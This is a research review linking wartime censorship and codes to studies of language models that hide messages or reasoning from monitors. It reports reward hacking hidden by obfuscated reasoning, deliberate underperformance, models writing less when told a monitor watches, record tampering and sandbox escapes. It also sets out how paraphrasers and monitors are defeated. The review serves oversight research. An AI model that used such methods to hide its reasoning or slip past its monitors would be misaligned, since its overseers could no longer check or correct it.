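The German censors passed Pryor's letters, which then went to MI9, the branch of British intelligence that helped prisoners escape. MI9 decoded them before sending them on to his family. In them, Pryor reported on munitions dumps and lost submarines, and asked for maps, German money and identity papers. KCUR's *World War II Code Is Broken, Decades After POW Used It* quotes a sentence in which he is pleased about his cousin's "latest event". The sentence contained coded information about HMS *Undine*,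 a British submarine.

Pryor's code used the first letters of words and a table he had memorized. Sentences written to fit it were bound to be stilted, and British officials warned relatives that some letters would "read a little strangely". Prisoners marked a coded letter with a small sign, such as a line under the signature, so MI9 did not have to search every letter for a message.

After the war Pryor forgot the code. His family knew the letters contained one but could not decode it. The University of Plymouth's *John Pryor Letter* describes how several attempts failed before David McMullan, a mathematics professor, worked it out from the little researchers knew about MI9's codes. A German censor with a pile of other letters to read had no realistic chance of doing the same. He could have held back every letter that seemed stilted, but many prisoners with nothing to hide must have written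 awkwardly too.

### Rewording a cable

Under the American rules of February 1942, a cable censor could do eight things with a message: pass it, delay it, delete part of it, suppress it, cancel it, return it for correction, refer it to the chief cable censor or paraphrase it.

Suppose a merchant cables "goods arrived safely". The censor can't tell whether the merchant and his correspondent have given the phrase a private meaning. If he suppresses the cable, he probably harms an honest business, and if he passes it, he may help a spy. If he changes it to "shipment received undamaged", an honest reader still learns what he needs to know, while a spy gets a phrase that is not on his list. Like Anderson's active warden, the censor doesn't need to know whether the merchant is a spy.

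Rewording suited cables because an operator had to retransmit the text anyway, and the recipient never saw the original. A postal censor could hold a letter or cut pieces out of it, but to reword it he would have had to forge the sender's handwriting or retype it.

Rewording Pryor's letters would have made them useless to MI9, because changing a few words would have changed the initial letters that carried his message. Rewording Dickinson's letters would have removed much less of hers. If a censor had changed "three Old English dolls" to "three antique dolls from England", the reader in Buenos Aires would still have learned that three of something were under repair. Any paraphrase accurate enough to be useful to a real doll collector would also have kept most of the naval information.

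### The first test on language models

In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) tested paraphrasing as a defence against hidden content in model output. They worried that a model might store intermediate results in its choice of words and read them back later. A second model could prevent this by rewriting the text at intervals, so the first model had to continue from the rewritten version.

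The models of 2023 were not good at hiding information, so Roger and Greenblatt wrote programs to do it. They assumed that a defence that stopped these programs would also stop the models. Each program hid a random string of bits in an answer to a question. GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote the answer, and a decoder then tried to recover the string. In most tests the original answers came from GPT-4, a stronger model. Roger and Greenblatt chose a weaker paraphraser because a model able to read the hidden message might also preserve it.

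They estimated how much got through from the number of bits in the message, *n*, and the proportion of messages that the decoder recovered perfectly, *f*:

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

The formula treats every message that doesn't arrive intact as completely scrambled, so it slightly underestimates the capacity, C. If a 30-bit message arrived intact 5 per cent of the time, C would be about 1.2 bits per answer.

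Before the rewriting, some of the programs could hide several bits in an answer without noticeably lowering its quality. Afterwards, only the programs that damaged the answers most got more than 1 bit through. Almost all of them got fewer than 2 bits through, or at most about 3 bits per kilobyte. A kilobyte is roughly a thousand characters, so at that rate, spelling out a hidden four-letter word would take about a thousand words of text. By comparison, the wording of a typical answer from one of the models used contained about 780 bits of free choice.

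Roger and Greenblatt concluded that such a low rate would make hidden reasoning mostly useless. That seems fair for a long calculation, which needs many intermediate results, but even a bit or two can matter in communication between models. A low average can also include a rare complete success. In the 30-bit example, one answer in twenty would deliver the whole message, and one success might be enough if the message were a password.

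The tests also favoured the paraphraser in that the programs did not look for its particular weaknesses, because Roger and Greenblatt assumed that a developer would train it last, after the other model could no longer adapt. They expected the defence to get harder if the best models became much more capable than the models that developers could trust to rewrite their output. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are both far behind current models, so the figure of 3 bits per kilobyte is a poor guide to how much hidden information would get through today.

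### Senders that can adapt

Later experiments gave the sender and receiver a chance to learn what survives. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models play a repeated game about a computer security incident. The sender knew which of four connections was malicious and had been told to keep this confidential. It summarized a public report that did not contain the answer. The receiver read the summary and chose a connection to block. Both then learned whether the choice was right.

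In games between two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, receivers chose correctly 98.8 per cent of the time after 60 rounds, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They had learned to recognize the answer from the sender's wording, and a monitor had approved every final summary.

When another copy of the model paraphrased those final summaries, the receivers' accuracy fell to 45 per cent. By Roger and Greenblatt's formula, the hidden information fell from about 1.9 bits per summary to about 0.14. But these receivers had learned only from the original wording. In three new games, Dineen and colleagues paraphrased every summary from the first round on, and all three pairs still learned to communicate. The sender could keep trying until it found differences that the paraphraser left in place, and the receiver could learn what they meant.

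Three games are a small sample, but training can produce a similar result. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) cites experiments by Mathew and colleagues in which two models learned to get hidden messages through a paraphraser after enough training against it. The *Roadmap* suggests training a model with one paraphraser and deploying it with a very different one, in the hope that a code that works against the first would fail against the second.

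Paraphrasing a model's reasoning during training may also help keep it readable, a benefit that wartime censors were not seeking. If the reasoning drifts into private shorthand, a paraphraser that cannot interpret it will garble it, and the model will get more answers wrong. Training that rewards correct answers would then push the model back towards language that the paraphraser can restate accurately. A developer would have to weigh this benefit against the risk of teaching the model to get around the paraphraser.

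Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that a paraphraser can translate a hidden message into words everyone understands instead of destroying it. They trained a small model to rewrite another model's reasoning about coin flips, in which code words stood for heads and tails. They rewarded the paraphraser when a model that did not know the code could use the rewritten text almost as well as one that did, and penalized it when the rewriting changed the answer of the model that knew the code.

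The advantage of knowing the code nearly disappeared, mainly because the outsider could now follow the reasoning. That result is much more useful to a monitor than a scrambled message. But Anwar and colleagues already had a model that knew the code and a question with a known answer, and a developer who only suspects a code may have neither.

### Wording and meaning

However good the paraphraser is, there is a limit to what paraphrasing can remove. Suppose that a perfect paraphraser reads a text, keeps only its meaning and expresses that meaning in fresh words. Let H be the hidden message, M the meaning of the original text and T the rewritten text. Since T depends on the original only through M, information theory gives

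I(H; T) ≤ I(H; M)

where I is the amount of information that one thing gives about another. The rewritten text can't reveal more about the hidden message than the meaning already did. If the message was only in the wording, the right-hand side is zero and nothing gets through. If it was in the meaning, all of it may get through, and Anwar and colleagues note that this is true by definition of any paraphraser that loses nothing.

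Real paraphrasers fall short of this ideal, keeping some of the original wording and losing some of the meaning. It is often unclear whether a feature of the text is part of the wording or the meaning. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of computer code in which two steps appear in a particular order. The order may be essential or a free choice, and a paraphraser that does not understand the whole program can't safely swap the steps. A weak paraphraser may also understand a choice but be unable to make another one. For instance, the example a text uses to illustrate an abstract idea could carry information, but replacing it requires thinking of an equally good one. Developers can reduce this problem by penalizing unusual choices before the text reaches the paraphraser.

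Zhou and May (2026) found in *Conceptual Steganography* that some information carried by the pattern of a model's reasoning survives ordinary paraphrasing, but that a paraphraser given better information about what to look for removes much of it.

### What rewriting costs

In Roger and Greenblatt's tests, paraphrasing did little harm to mathematics answers. The judge compared how good the working looked without checking the final answer, so it may have missed some errors. Paraphrasing lowered the quality of good answers to open-ended questions by 8 per cent, even when they contained no hidden message. Roger and Greenblatt expect more damage where exact wording matters, as in poetry.

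Rewriting can also change or lose facts. Dineen and colleagues found that some of their rewritten summaries no longer matched the report, and paraphrases in the work by Anwar and colleagues lost financial details. When an honest agent is helping to manage a computer network or a loan application, one wrong figure could matter more than a small chance of a hidden message.

At October 2023 prices, using GPT-3.5-Turbo to paraphrase GPT-4's output added only about 5 per cent to the cost, though it added about 50 per cent to the time. The Office of Censorship could not have reworded a million letters a week at any reasonable price, so its censors had to decide which messages were suspicious. A developer can afford to rewrite every output, and so can disrupt codes that nobody has noticed, but this adds expense and delay to honest text too.

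Paraphrasing a model's reasoning while it is still working may hurt its performance more than training it on paraphrased reasoning. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* welcomed the finding that such training did not hurt performance, but noted that an exploratory attempt to paraphrase a model's reasoning as it worked had gone badly. The paraphrasing could have removed information hidden in the original wording, but it could also have dropped a necessary detail or left the model working from an unfamiliar style.

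Paraphrasing can also remove evidence. Wartime censors noticed the first doll letter because it read strangely, and a good paraphrase would probably have made it read better. The Office of Censorship kept the texts of intercepted messages, which fill 4,340 rolls of microfilm according to the National Archives' *Records of the Office of Censorship*. A developer can store a model's original text much more cheaply and give it to the monitor, while the intended reader gets only the paraphrase.

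## Leaving things out of the text

The simplest response to censorship is to leave a thought out of the text. Paraphrasing can destroy a hidden message, but it has no effect on a thought that was never written. Language models can also leave things out, because they can do some of their work without writing it down.

### Silence and how to count it

In a 1983 essay for The New York Review of Books, the Lithuanian poet Tomas Venclova described a Soviet biologist who submitted a monograph called *Colonial Polyps*. The editor objected that "colonial" would offend peoples who had freed themselves from imperialism, and suggested *Developing Polyps*. Soviet publications also left out hunger, bribery, earthquakes and Solzhenitsyn. Venclova thought that every official writer had an inner censor and knew what would pass, which saved editors and state censors a good deal of work.

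Self-censorship is hard to count because it leaves no text to examine. A biologist who avoided polyps out of caution and one who preferred to study beetles would look the same in their publications.

Survey researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many people hide an opinion. They give half the respondents a list of harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same list plus one sensitive statement, such as a criticism of the government. Respondents never reveal which statements they agree with, but the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive one. If the averages were 1.5 and 1.9, about 40 per cent would hold the critical view. If only 15 per cent admitted to it when asked directly, about 25 per cent would be hiding it.

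Silence is probably more common than code, since it takes no skill and doesn't depend on a reader who understands it, but this is a guess based on how easy silence is. Even a reliable survey of this kind could not confirm it, because someone who hides an opinion from an interviewer may make a coded joke about river crabs the same evening. Venclova's evidence doesn't settle the matter either, because he was writing about professional authors, who were better at codes than most people and had more reason to use them.

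### Omissions that readers noticed

Venclova wrote that Soviet censors would also, sooner or later, ask an author to add something, and that the first sign of a decent writer in Eastern Europe was that he tried not to. Readers could notice when a tribute was missing because they had seen so many tributes elsewhere.

Information theory gives a rough measure of how noticeable an omission is. If a proportion *p* of comparable texts leave something out, its absence conveys log₂(1/*p*) bits. If 95 of every 100 articles about Soviet farming praised the system, the absence of praise would convey about 4.3 bits, and its presence less than a tenth of a bit. If half the articles left it out, its absence would convey only one bit. This measures only how surprising the omission is, and a reader would still have to decide whether the author refused to praise the system or an editor cut the praise for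 space.

Because the praise conveyed little, authors also used it to hide dangerous passages. The critic Kornei Chukovsky described writers who surrounded such a passage with loyal phrases, expecting readers to skip the phrases because they were sick of them.

A story can also stop just before the forbidden part. Venclova gives the example of a film set in Stalin's time that shows the outline of a railway wagon on a distant track, and then of a sentry. The audience can guess that the wagon holds prisoners. No line of dialogue mentions them, so a censor has nothing in particular to cut, and the film-maker can say the wagon contained military supplies. But as with the Aesopian poems, the audience needs prior knowledge to understand the scene, in this case knowledge of the camps.

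### A penalty on reasoning text

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's reasoning text during training. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

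If the number of shortcuts also rose by about 26 per cent, there were about 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while those the model mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to about 80. The much larger fall in vocabulary suggests that the model also discussed the shortcuts it still mentioned more briefly or in milder words.

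The model did not need to intend this. Training makes whatever scored well more likely, and an attempt that takes a shortcut loses points only if it discusses the shortcut. In a comparable run after Google removed the reasoning from view, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and was not part of any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

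OpenAI researchers had warned of the same problem in 2025. They found that a fairly simple monitor, GPT-4o with suitable instructions, was very good at catching a stronger model's reward hacking from its reasoning. They then used such a monitor to penalize the model during training. According to the research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, this kind of training can leave the misbehaviour in place and make it undetectable to the monitor. The OpenAI researchers advised developers not to train reasoning text to look good. Google cited its own accidental run as a reason to follow the same policy.

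A developer who follows that policy and never grades the reasoning could still make it less candid by grading the final answer. The same research note describes training that penalized a model only for admitting in its final answer that it had cheated. The model stopped admitting it in its reasoning as well.

Skaf and colleagues penalized small models for using certain words, and the models found substitutes because they still had to keep track of the coin or the characters to get the answer right. But a model doesn't need to write "this is a shortcut" to take one, so it can leave that sentence out without doing worse on the task.

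Accidentally grading a model's reasoning does not always do visible damage. OpenAI found that it had done this with several models, investigated, and concluded that the effect on monitoring was unlikely to be substantial. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80 per cent of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The effect presumably depends on how much pressure the grading puts on the reasoning and how much the model gains by leaving things out.

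### Work done without written steps

Most people can multiply seven by eight in their heads but need paper for seven-digit numbers. A language model has a similar limit. If a calculation is short enough to fit within its fixed stack of layers, the model can give the answer without writing out any working. The steps then exist only as numbers inside the model, so the text contains no code to break.

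The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this ability with competition mathematics. It tells a model to answer immediately and finds the difficulty at which the model gets half the problems right. It expresses that difficulty as the time a strong student would need, which it calls a time horizon. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives AISI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra as 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure.

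By December, when Taylor and colleagues published AISI's fuller results, the estimate was about 40 minutes. No model tested before Astra had exceeded about six minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) ("AI Learns 'Mental Arithmetic' and Can Dodge Monitoring Too?"), a Chinese news report on the findings.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reached a similar figure from a wider set of tasks. It estimated that Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. A forecast based on models up to April 2026 had suggested that horizons might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

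The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that Astra would fail long tasks. Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the 37 sets of tasks, so there were too few hard problems to show where its ability ran out. The results on short-answer tasks alone implied a horizon of two and a half hours. Adding ten imaginary sets of tasks, each taking a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assuming that Astra would fail all of them lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. When a commenter asked what justified the assumption, the reply was that Astra already did badly on some much shorter puzzles, so it would hardly manage a day's work in its head.

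The ability is uneven. Without writing anything, Astra could follow a chain of ten look-ups perfectly, but it solved only 31 per cent of the sudoku problems and 15 per cent of those in KenKen, a related number puzzle. Requiring an 80 per cent success rate instead of 50 per cent also cuts the horizon from 19 minutes to about a minute and a half.

Meaningless text can help a model work out more without writing down its reasoning. When the testers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each question, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose about 12 percentage points from 77 per cent. The numbers were unrelated to the problems. They probably helped because a model computes something at every token it reads, so 500 extra tokens allowed more computation in parallel. The effect was smaller on most other tasks, and short runs of numbers lowered the score on one strategy test.

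If a model could get the same benefit from text it wrote itself, a page of harmless remarks might help it solve a problem without encoding any part of the solution. A monitor that searched those remarks for a hidden message would find none. But the test put the filler in the question, so it doesn't show that filler the model writes itself would work as well.

### Control over what the reasoning contains

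A model that can solve a problem without writing out its steps may still write down things it was meant to leave out. OpenAI's CoT-Control tests how well models can control their reasoning text. It gives a model an ordinary problem and an instruction about its reasoning, such as to avoid a certain word or use only lowercase letters. The score is the share of reasoning texts that follow the instruction.

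When OpenAI published the test in March 2026, the 13 models it had tried scored between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, the paper on the test, gives the example of a genetics problem that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work through without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions of that kind 5 per cent of the time.

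Six months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time in reasoning texts of roughly a thousand tokens, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. In AISI's version of the test, Astra complied 93 per cent of the time and Sol 48 per cent.

In one example, models were told to name the official who was known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about anything else. GPT-5.5 and Sol both wrote down the name William Clark. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window in its reasoning, then gave the right answer. The description contains no hidden message. Astra most likely recalled the name in a single step without needing the reasoning text, so a monitor couldn't learn from that text where the answer came from.

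Models may have had good control for longer than these figures suggest. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on CoT-Control than any of the current models, and that nobody knew this when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out because the test didn't exist yet.

The cause of the improvement is also unclear. In March, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning cut a small open model's control to less than a tenth of its previous level, but in November it found that reinforcement learning can increase control. The two studies used different models, and the type of training may matter more than the amount.

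OpenAI and AISI both found that models have less control over their reasoning as it gets longer. According to 凤凰网, recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out what AISI tells them to, but they still have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. People have the same difficulty when they try not to mention something in a long conversation.

### Omission without instructions to hide

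Following an instruction about lowercase letters is very different from concealing a crime, so OpenAI also tested what Astra leaves out of its reasoning without being asked to. In ordinary tasks, a monitor reading Astra's reasoning did worse than one reading Sol's, mainly because Astra wrote less and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. When the two models' texts were equally long, most of the difference disappeared.

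In one test about health questions, added information changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent argument for them. Astra's final answers acknowledged the added information more often than Sol's did, which makes this a less clear case of concealment. In a set of coding tasks that could only be passed by cheating, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol was more likely to call its own a way around the rules. OpenAI did not take Astra's wording as proof of deliberate disguise.

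A more worrying result came from a test in which OpenAI told Astra to break into a planted target. When OpenAI didn't mention monitoring, the monitor caught every successful attack from the reasoning text alone. OpenAI then added one message saying that a monitor could see the reasoning but not the actions, without asking Astra to hide anything. The monitor caught substantially fewer attacks because Astra wrote much less. Some successful attacks contained no reasoning text, even at the settings that allow the most reasoning. A second monitor that could also see the actions caught every attack.

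Awareness of monitoring did not always have this effect. OpenAI also told Astra to do badly on purpose in a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. Telling Astra about the monitor made no real difference to how often the monitor detected the deliberate mistakes. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught less than 11 per cent of them, though it still caught nearly all of Sol's under the same instruction.

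In that test, a general monitor from OpenAI's own safety system read the full record but flagged almost none of either model's deliberate mistakes. A wrong choice of letter looks like an honest error. Unless the reasoning contains an admission, the record may contain no evidence that the mistake was deliberate.

### What long tasks still force into the text

Korbak and colleagues based their case for monitoring on tasks too long for a model to do without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI's tests of Astra support that case. OpenAI gave Astra a software job and a secret mathematics problem, and asked it to hide the answer in the code without a monitor noticing. Each problem normally took Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve. Sol almost completely failed some problems that it could solve when they were its only task. Astra solved them, but the monitor always caught it working on them.

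The monitor was looking specifically for irrelevant mathematics, which is easier than watching for any kind of trouble. Even so, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could disguise long reasoning as something else. 凤凰网 also reports that some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity while their reasoning remained transparent.

On this evidence, omission is a more immediate problem than hidden codes. Information that a monitor was reading was enough to make Astra leave out incriminating material, but Astra did not conceal long reasoning even when OpenAI asked it to. The practical question is how much harm a model could do with the reasoning it can leave out.

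Commenters on the time-horizon estimate disagreed about this. One argued that even four minutes of thought is enough for a person to decide to escape and pick a harmless-looking first move, and that a model can think for that long repeatedly during a long task. Another replied that 15 minutes to an hour is too short to plan a serious escape past good monitors if the measurements are genuine and the developers are competent, but doubted that either condition holds.

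Which of them is right depends partly on how reliably the model makes each decision. Suppose that a plan needs ten decisions in a row and the model makes each one silently. If it gets each decision right 80 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole plan succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. If the decisions are easier and it gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, that rises to about 90 per cent. Silent planning is therefore most dangerous where the individual steps are easy. The model would also need its earlier conclusions at later steps, so it would have to work them out again or leave traces of them in its actions.

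AISI's tests of whether models could escape a sandbox, an environment that limits what a model can reach, fit this pattern. The monitor saw only the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

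A monitor could also treat missing reasoning as evidence, as Soviet readers did with missing praise. If a model normally writes two thousand words before attacking a network, an attack with no reasoning text is very surprising. But empty reasoning is weaker evidence when it is common. Astra already writes less than Sol in ordinary work and leaves its reasoning empty more often, so each instance is less suspicious.

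Outside investigators often see only a summary of the reasoning, which adds to the difficulty. In long simulated cyberattacks, AISI found that up to 80 per cent of Astra's summaries were missing. The service had not supplied them, so the gaps gave AISI no evidence about what the model had chosen to write.

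## Tests of whether language models can hide messages and reasoning

OpenAI found no sign that Astra could disguise long reasoning as something else. Other researchers have tested that ability more systematically by asking or training models to hide messages or reasoning and measuring how well they do it. Many models can already hide a short message they are given. They are much worse at reasoning inside text that appears to be about another subject, an ability that would do more damage to monitoring.

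### Arithmetic in a love letter

Suppose the warden lets Alice send Bob only love letters, and she wants to tell him that the escape is on the 14th. In hidden messaging, she already knows the date before she writes, so she has one number to hide and can take as long as she likes over the wording.

Now suppose she has to work out the date from the guards' rota, by adding up more shifts than she can manage in her head. If she writes each subtotal on a scrap of paper in a private shorthand, reads it back and adds the next shift, she is using encoded reasoning. A warden who found the scrap could not read it, but he would see that she was working on something.

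The hardest case is hidden reasoning, where the love letter is the only paper she has for working out the total. She has to hide each subtotal in a sentence about missing Bob, read it back, add the next shift and hide the new subtotal in the next sentence. If she misreads one subtotal, every later one will be wrong. The result also has to pass as a love letter.

Schulz and colleagues explain why hidden reasoning, the last skill, matters most to developers. If a dangerous plan takes more reasoning than a model can do without writing it out, and the model's written reasoning contains nothing of the kind, a developer can argue that the model is not making the plan. Hidden reasoning would defeat this argument because the text would contain the reasoning but nobody would see it. Unreadable shorthand is less of a threat because the developer would notice it, and planting a message does not help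 a model think.

### Three conditions and two baselines

Schulz and colleagues gave models an ordinary question to answer and a separate hidden problem. They switched off the models' usual reasoning and looked for hidden content in the answers, because a failure in the reasoning text might have meant only that a model had little control over that text.

In the messaging condition, the researchers supplied the values to hide. In the encoded reasoning condition, the model worked through the hidden problem in an unreadable code and had no other question to answer. In the hidden reasoning condition, it had to work out the values itself and hide each one in its answer to an ordinary question.

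The hidden problem had two baselines. In one the model answered immediately, and in the other it wrote out its working in plain language. The first comparison is more important, because a model that does no better with hidden reasoning than when it answers immediately may have worked out the answer internally, without using the hidden values it wrote.

Some of the hidden problems were running totals, which a model can partly shortcut by combining many additions at once. The others were shell games, in which the model tracked a ball under one of five cups as the cups changed places. The order of the moves matters, and together they generate A₅, a group of 60 rearrangements. It is the smallest group that cannot be built from groups in which order makes no difference. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a model with a fixed number of layers cannot track the ball through a long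 enough series of moves without writing down where it is.

A monitor, GPT-5-mini, scored each answer from 1 to 10 for whether it contained anything that did not help answer the ordinary question. A score of 3 or less counted as covert. In a check of the monitor, ordinary answers averaged between 1.0 and 1.5, and answers with obviously misplaced material averaged between 7.0 and 9.9. The score measures how a text looks to a reader who does not know the code. A monitor that knew the code could have read most of the hidden values directly.

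### Prompts, rewards and worked examples

The first tests used only instructions and a few examples. Several of the eight models could hide a message accurately and covertly. Gemini 3.5 Flash conveyed 87 per cent of the values with an average suspicion score of 1.2. When hiding their reasoning, models were accurate or covert but almost never both, and on the shell game none did better than when it answered immediately. Only GPT-5.5 did significantly better with encoded reasoning than without any written working.

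The models typically got the first few hidden values right and guessed the rest. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out those first values silently and then wrote them down, which only hides a message. To reason through the hidden text, the models would have had to read the hidden values back and use them.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a medium-sized model. It learned encoded reasoning almost at once and messaging within about a hundred training steps, which are small adjustments to the model. After 760 steps of training in hidden reasoning, it got 69 per cent of the values right in problems with five values, each with two possibilities. A model that got the first two values right and guessed the other three would average 70 per cent. By then its answers had the lowest possible suspicion score, so it had learned to make them look innocent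 but not to hide reasoning in them.

Letting the model invent its own code didn't help with hidden reasoning. The model reached 98 per cent in encoded reasoning and 99 per cent in messaging within 140 steps, but stayed between 54 and 59 per cent in hidden reasoning, where guessing would give 50.

Training by reward can strengthen a skill only after the model has happened to use it. Supervised training avoids this problem by showing the model correct examples to imitate. The table gives the number of steps six models needed to get 95 per cent of the hidden values right.

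| Model | Running total: messaging | Running total: hidden reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | not by 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | not by 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not by 21,000 | 1,900 | not by 19,000 |
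| Inkling | 1,000 | not by 2,000 | not tested | not tested |

Encoded reasoning never took more than 200 steps. Hidden reasoning succeeded in six of the eleven runs and took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging. Two of the five failures are weak evidence, because the researchers stopped Inkling's run, and Qwen's on the shell game, after only twice as many steps as messaging had needed, and every successful run took more than twice as many. Inkling was the largest of the six models, but because its run was stopped early, its failure is little evidence of whether hidden reasoning stays hard as models grow.

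Qwen's success on the running total came suddenly. For 4,300 steps it got no complete sequence of nine values right, and after about 9,500 steps it still got fewer than 10 per cent right. It then passed 90 per cent within roughly 900 steps. A developer who had tested it at step 9,000 would probably have concluded that it could not learn the skill.

Schulz and colleagues suggest that hidden reasoning is hard because, for each token that carries a hidden value, the model must recover the previous value, calculate the next one, hide it and continue a sensible answer, all at once. Encoded reasoning doesn't require the model to continue a sensible answer, while messaging involves no calculation. The experiments were not designed to test this explanation, but it fits the finding that models can learn both simpler skills without being able to combine them.

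### A cover task with arbitrary choices

Hidden reasoning worked on one cover task, in which the model had to try many ways of packing items into a bag and report the best one. Nobody expects the attempts to follow a pattern, so a choice that carries hidden information doesn't stand out.

On this task, nine models tried to keep track of a hidden value through 24 changes, and only GPT-5.5 succeeded. It gave the right final answer 92 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent when it answered without written reasoning, which is about what guessing would give. Its hidden values were correct at every step, so it presumably made its mistakes when it reported the final answer.

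The smaller Qwen model also learned to do this after about twenty steps of reinforcement learning. A much larger Qwen model learned it even when nothing in the training checked the hidden values, which is closer to how the skill might develop by accident. Its average suspicion score of 5.2 was too high for its answers to count as covert by the researchers' standard, but the score was still falling when training ended.

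The researchers think the packing task made hidden reasoning nearly the same as encoded reasoning, because the model had no other work to do at the points where it hid a value. Wartime censors banned chess moves and flower orders because they were also free choices that nobody could check. A developer can't ban every arbitrary choice from an AI agent's work. Code alone is full of them, such as variable names, and Schulz and colleagues recommend that monitors look at these choices closely. A developer could also remove some of them by having a program standardize variable names before the model rereads its code.

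### Planting a known message

In a separate test of messaging, *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) asked 34 models to answer an everyday question while using an acrostic to hide a sequence of digits they already knew. Claude Opus 4.5 did best. With four digits to hide, it got the whole sequence right in 54 per cent of trials and got 92 per cent of the individual digits right. With sixteen, it never got the whole sequence right and got only 29 per cent of the digits right.

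Opus 4.5 scored 100 per cent on sequences of eight single digits, but the digits were evenly spaced, which allows only three rising sequences: 0 to 7, 1 to 8 and 2 to 9. Choosing one of three conveys about 1.6 bits, whereas an arbitrary eight-digit number conveys nearly 27. The score shows that the model could hide eight characters in the right order, but sending an arbitrary password would be harder.

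Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the monitor, missed about 99% of Opus 4.5's single-digit messages. It looked for anything odd in the answer without being told what kind of code to check for. A simple program that checked the right place would have been more likely to catch the messages, though it would also have to allow for patterns that occur by chance.

The share of numbers that Anthropic's Opus models hid correctly, averaged over all lengths, rose from 43 per cent for Opus 4 to 55 per cent for Opus 4.5. The trend is hard to follow further because Claude Opus 4.7 refused and returned empty answers in a preliminary test. GPT-5.2 refused the instruction but still hid part of the sequence in 6 of 644 trials.

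*StegoBench* (2026) tested supervised training on 18 ways of hiding messages in text. Training worked when hiding the message required only local choices between tokens. This makes sense because language models write one token at a time, and a local choice doesn't require planning the rest of the text.

Two people normally have to agree on a code before they can exchange hidden messages, but two copies of a model may not need to. Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues (2026), in *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?*, asked Claude Fable 5.1 to hide 50 short messages in drawings by any method it liked. They then showed each drawing to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it contained a message. Fable used much the same method in 33 of the 50 drawings. They sorted the drawings into five styles and gave an example of each, and the fresh copies had read the message in four of these five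 examples. Because the model's methods are predictable, a developer could also look for hidden messages, either by asking another copy to find them or by learning which methods the model uses most.

### Hidden reasoning against meaningless filler

Karpov also tested whether five Claude and GPT models could solve arithmetic problems, equations and mazes while appearing to answer another question. He adjusted the difficulty for each model and kept only problems that the model had solved when it wrote out its reasoning openly but failed when it answered immediately. Hidden reasoning should help most on these problems.

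He added a baseline in which the model wrote a long run of meaningless filler before answering. Filler gives a model extra computation but nowhere to record its intermediate results. Hidden reasoning counted as a success only if the answer was right, the monitor noticed nothing, and the model failed the same problem both with filler and when it answered immediately. The success rate was at most 11 per cent for any combination of model and problem type, and zero for most. The monitor tended to catch models that solved the hidden problems, and most of the models it missed had failed to solve them.

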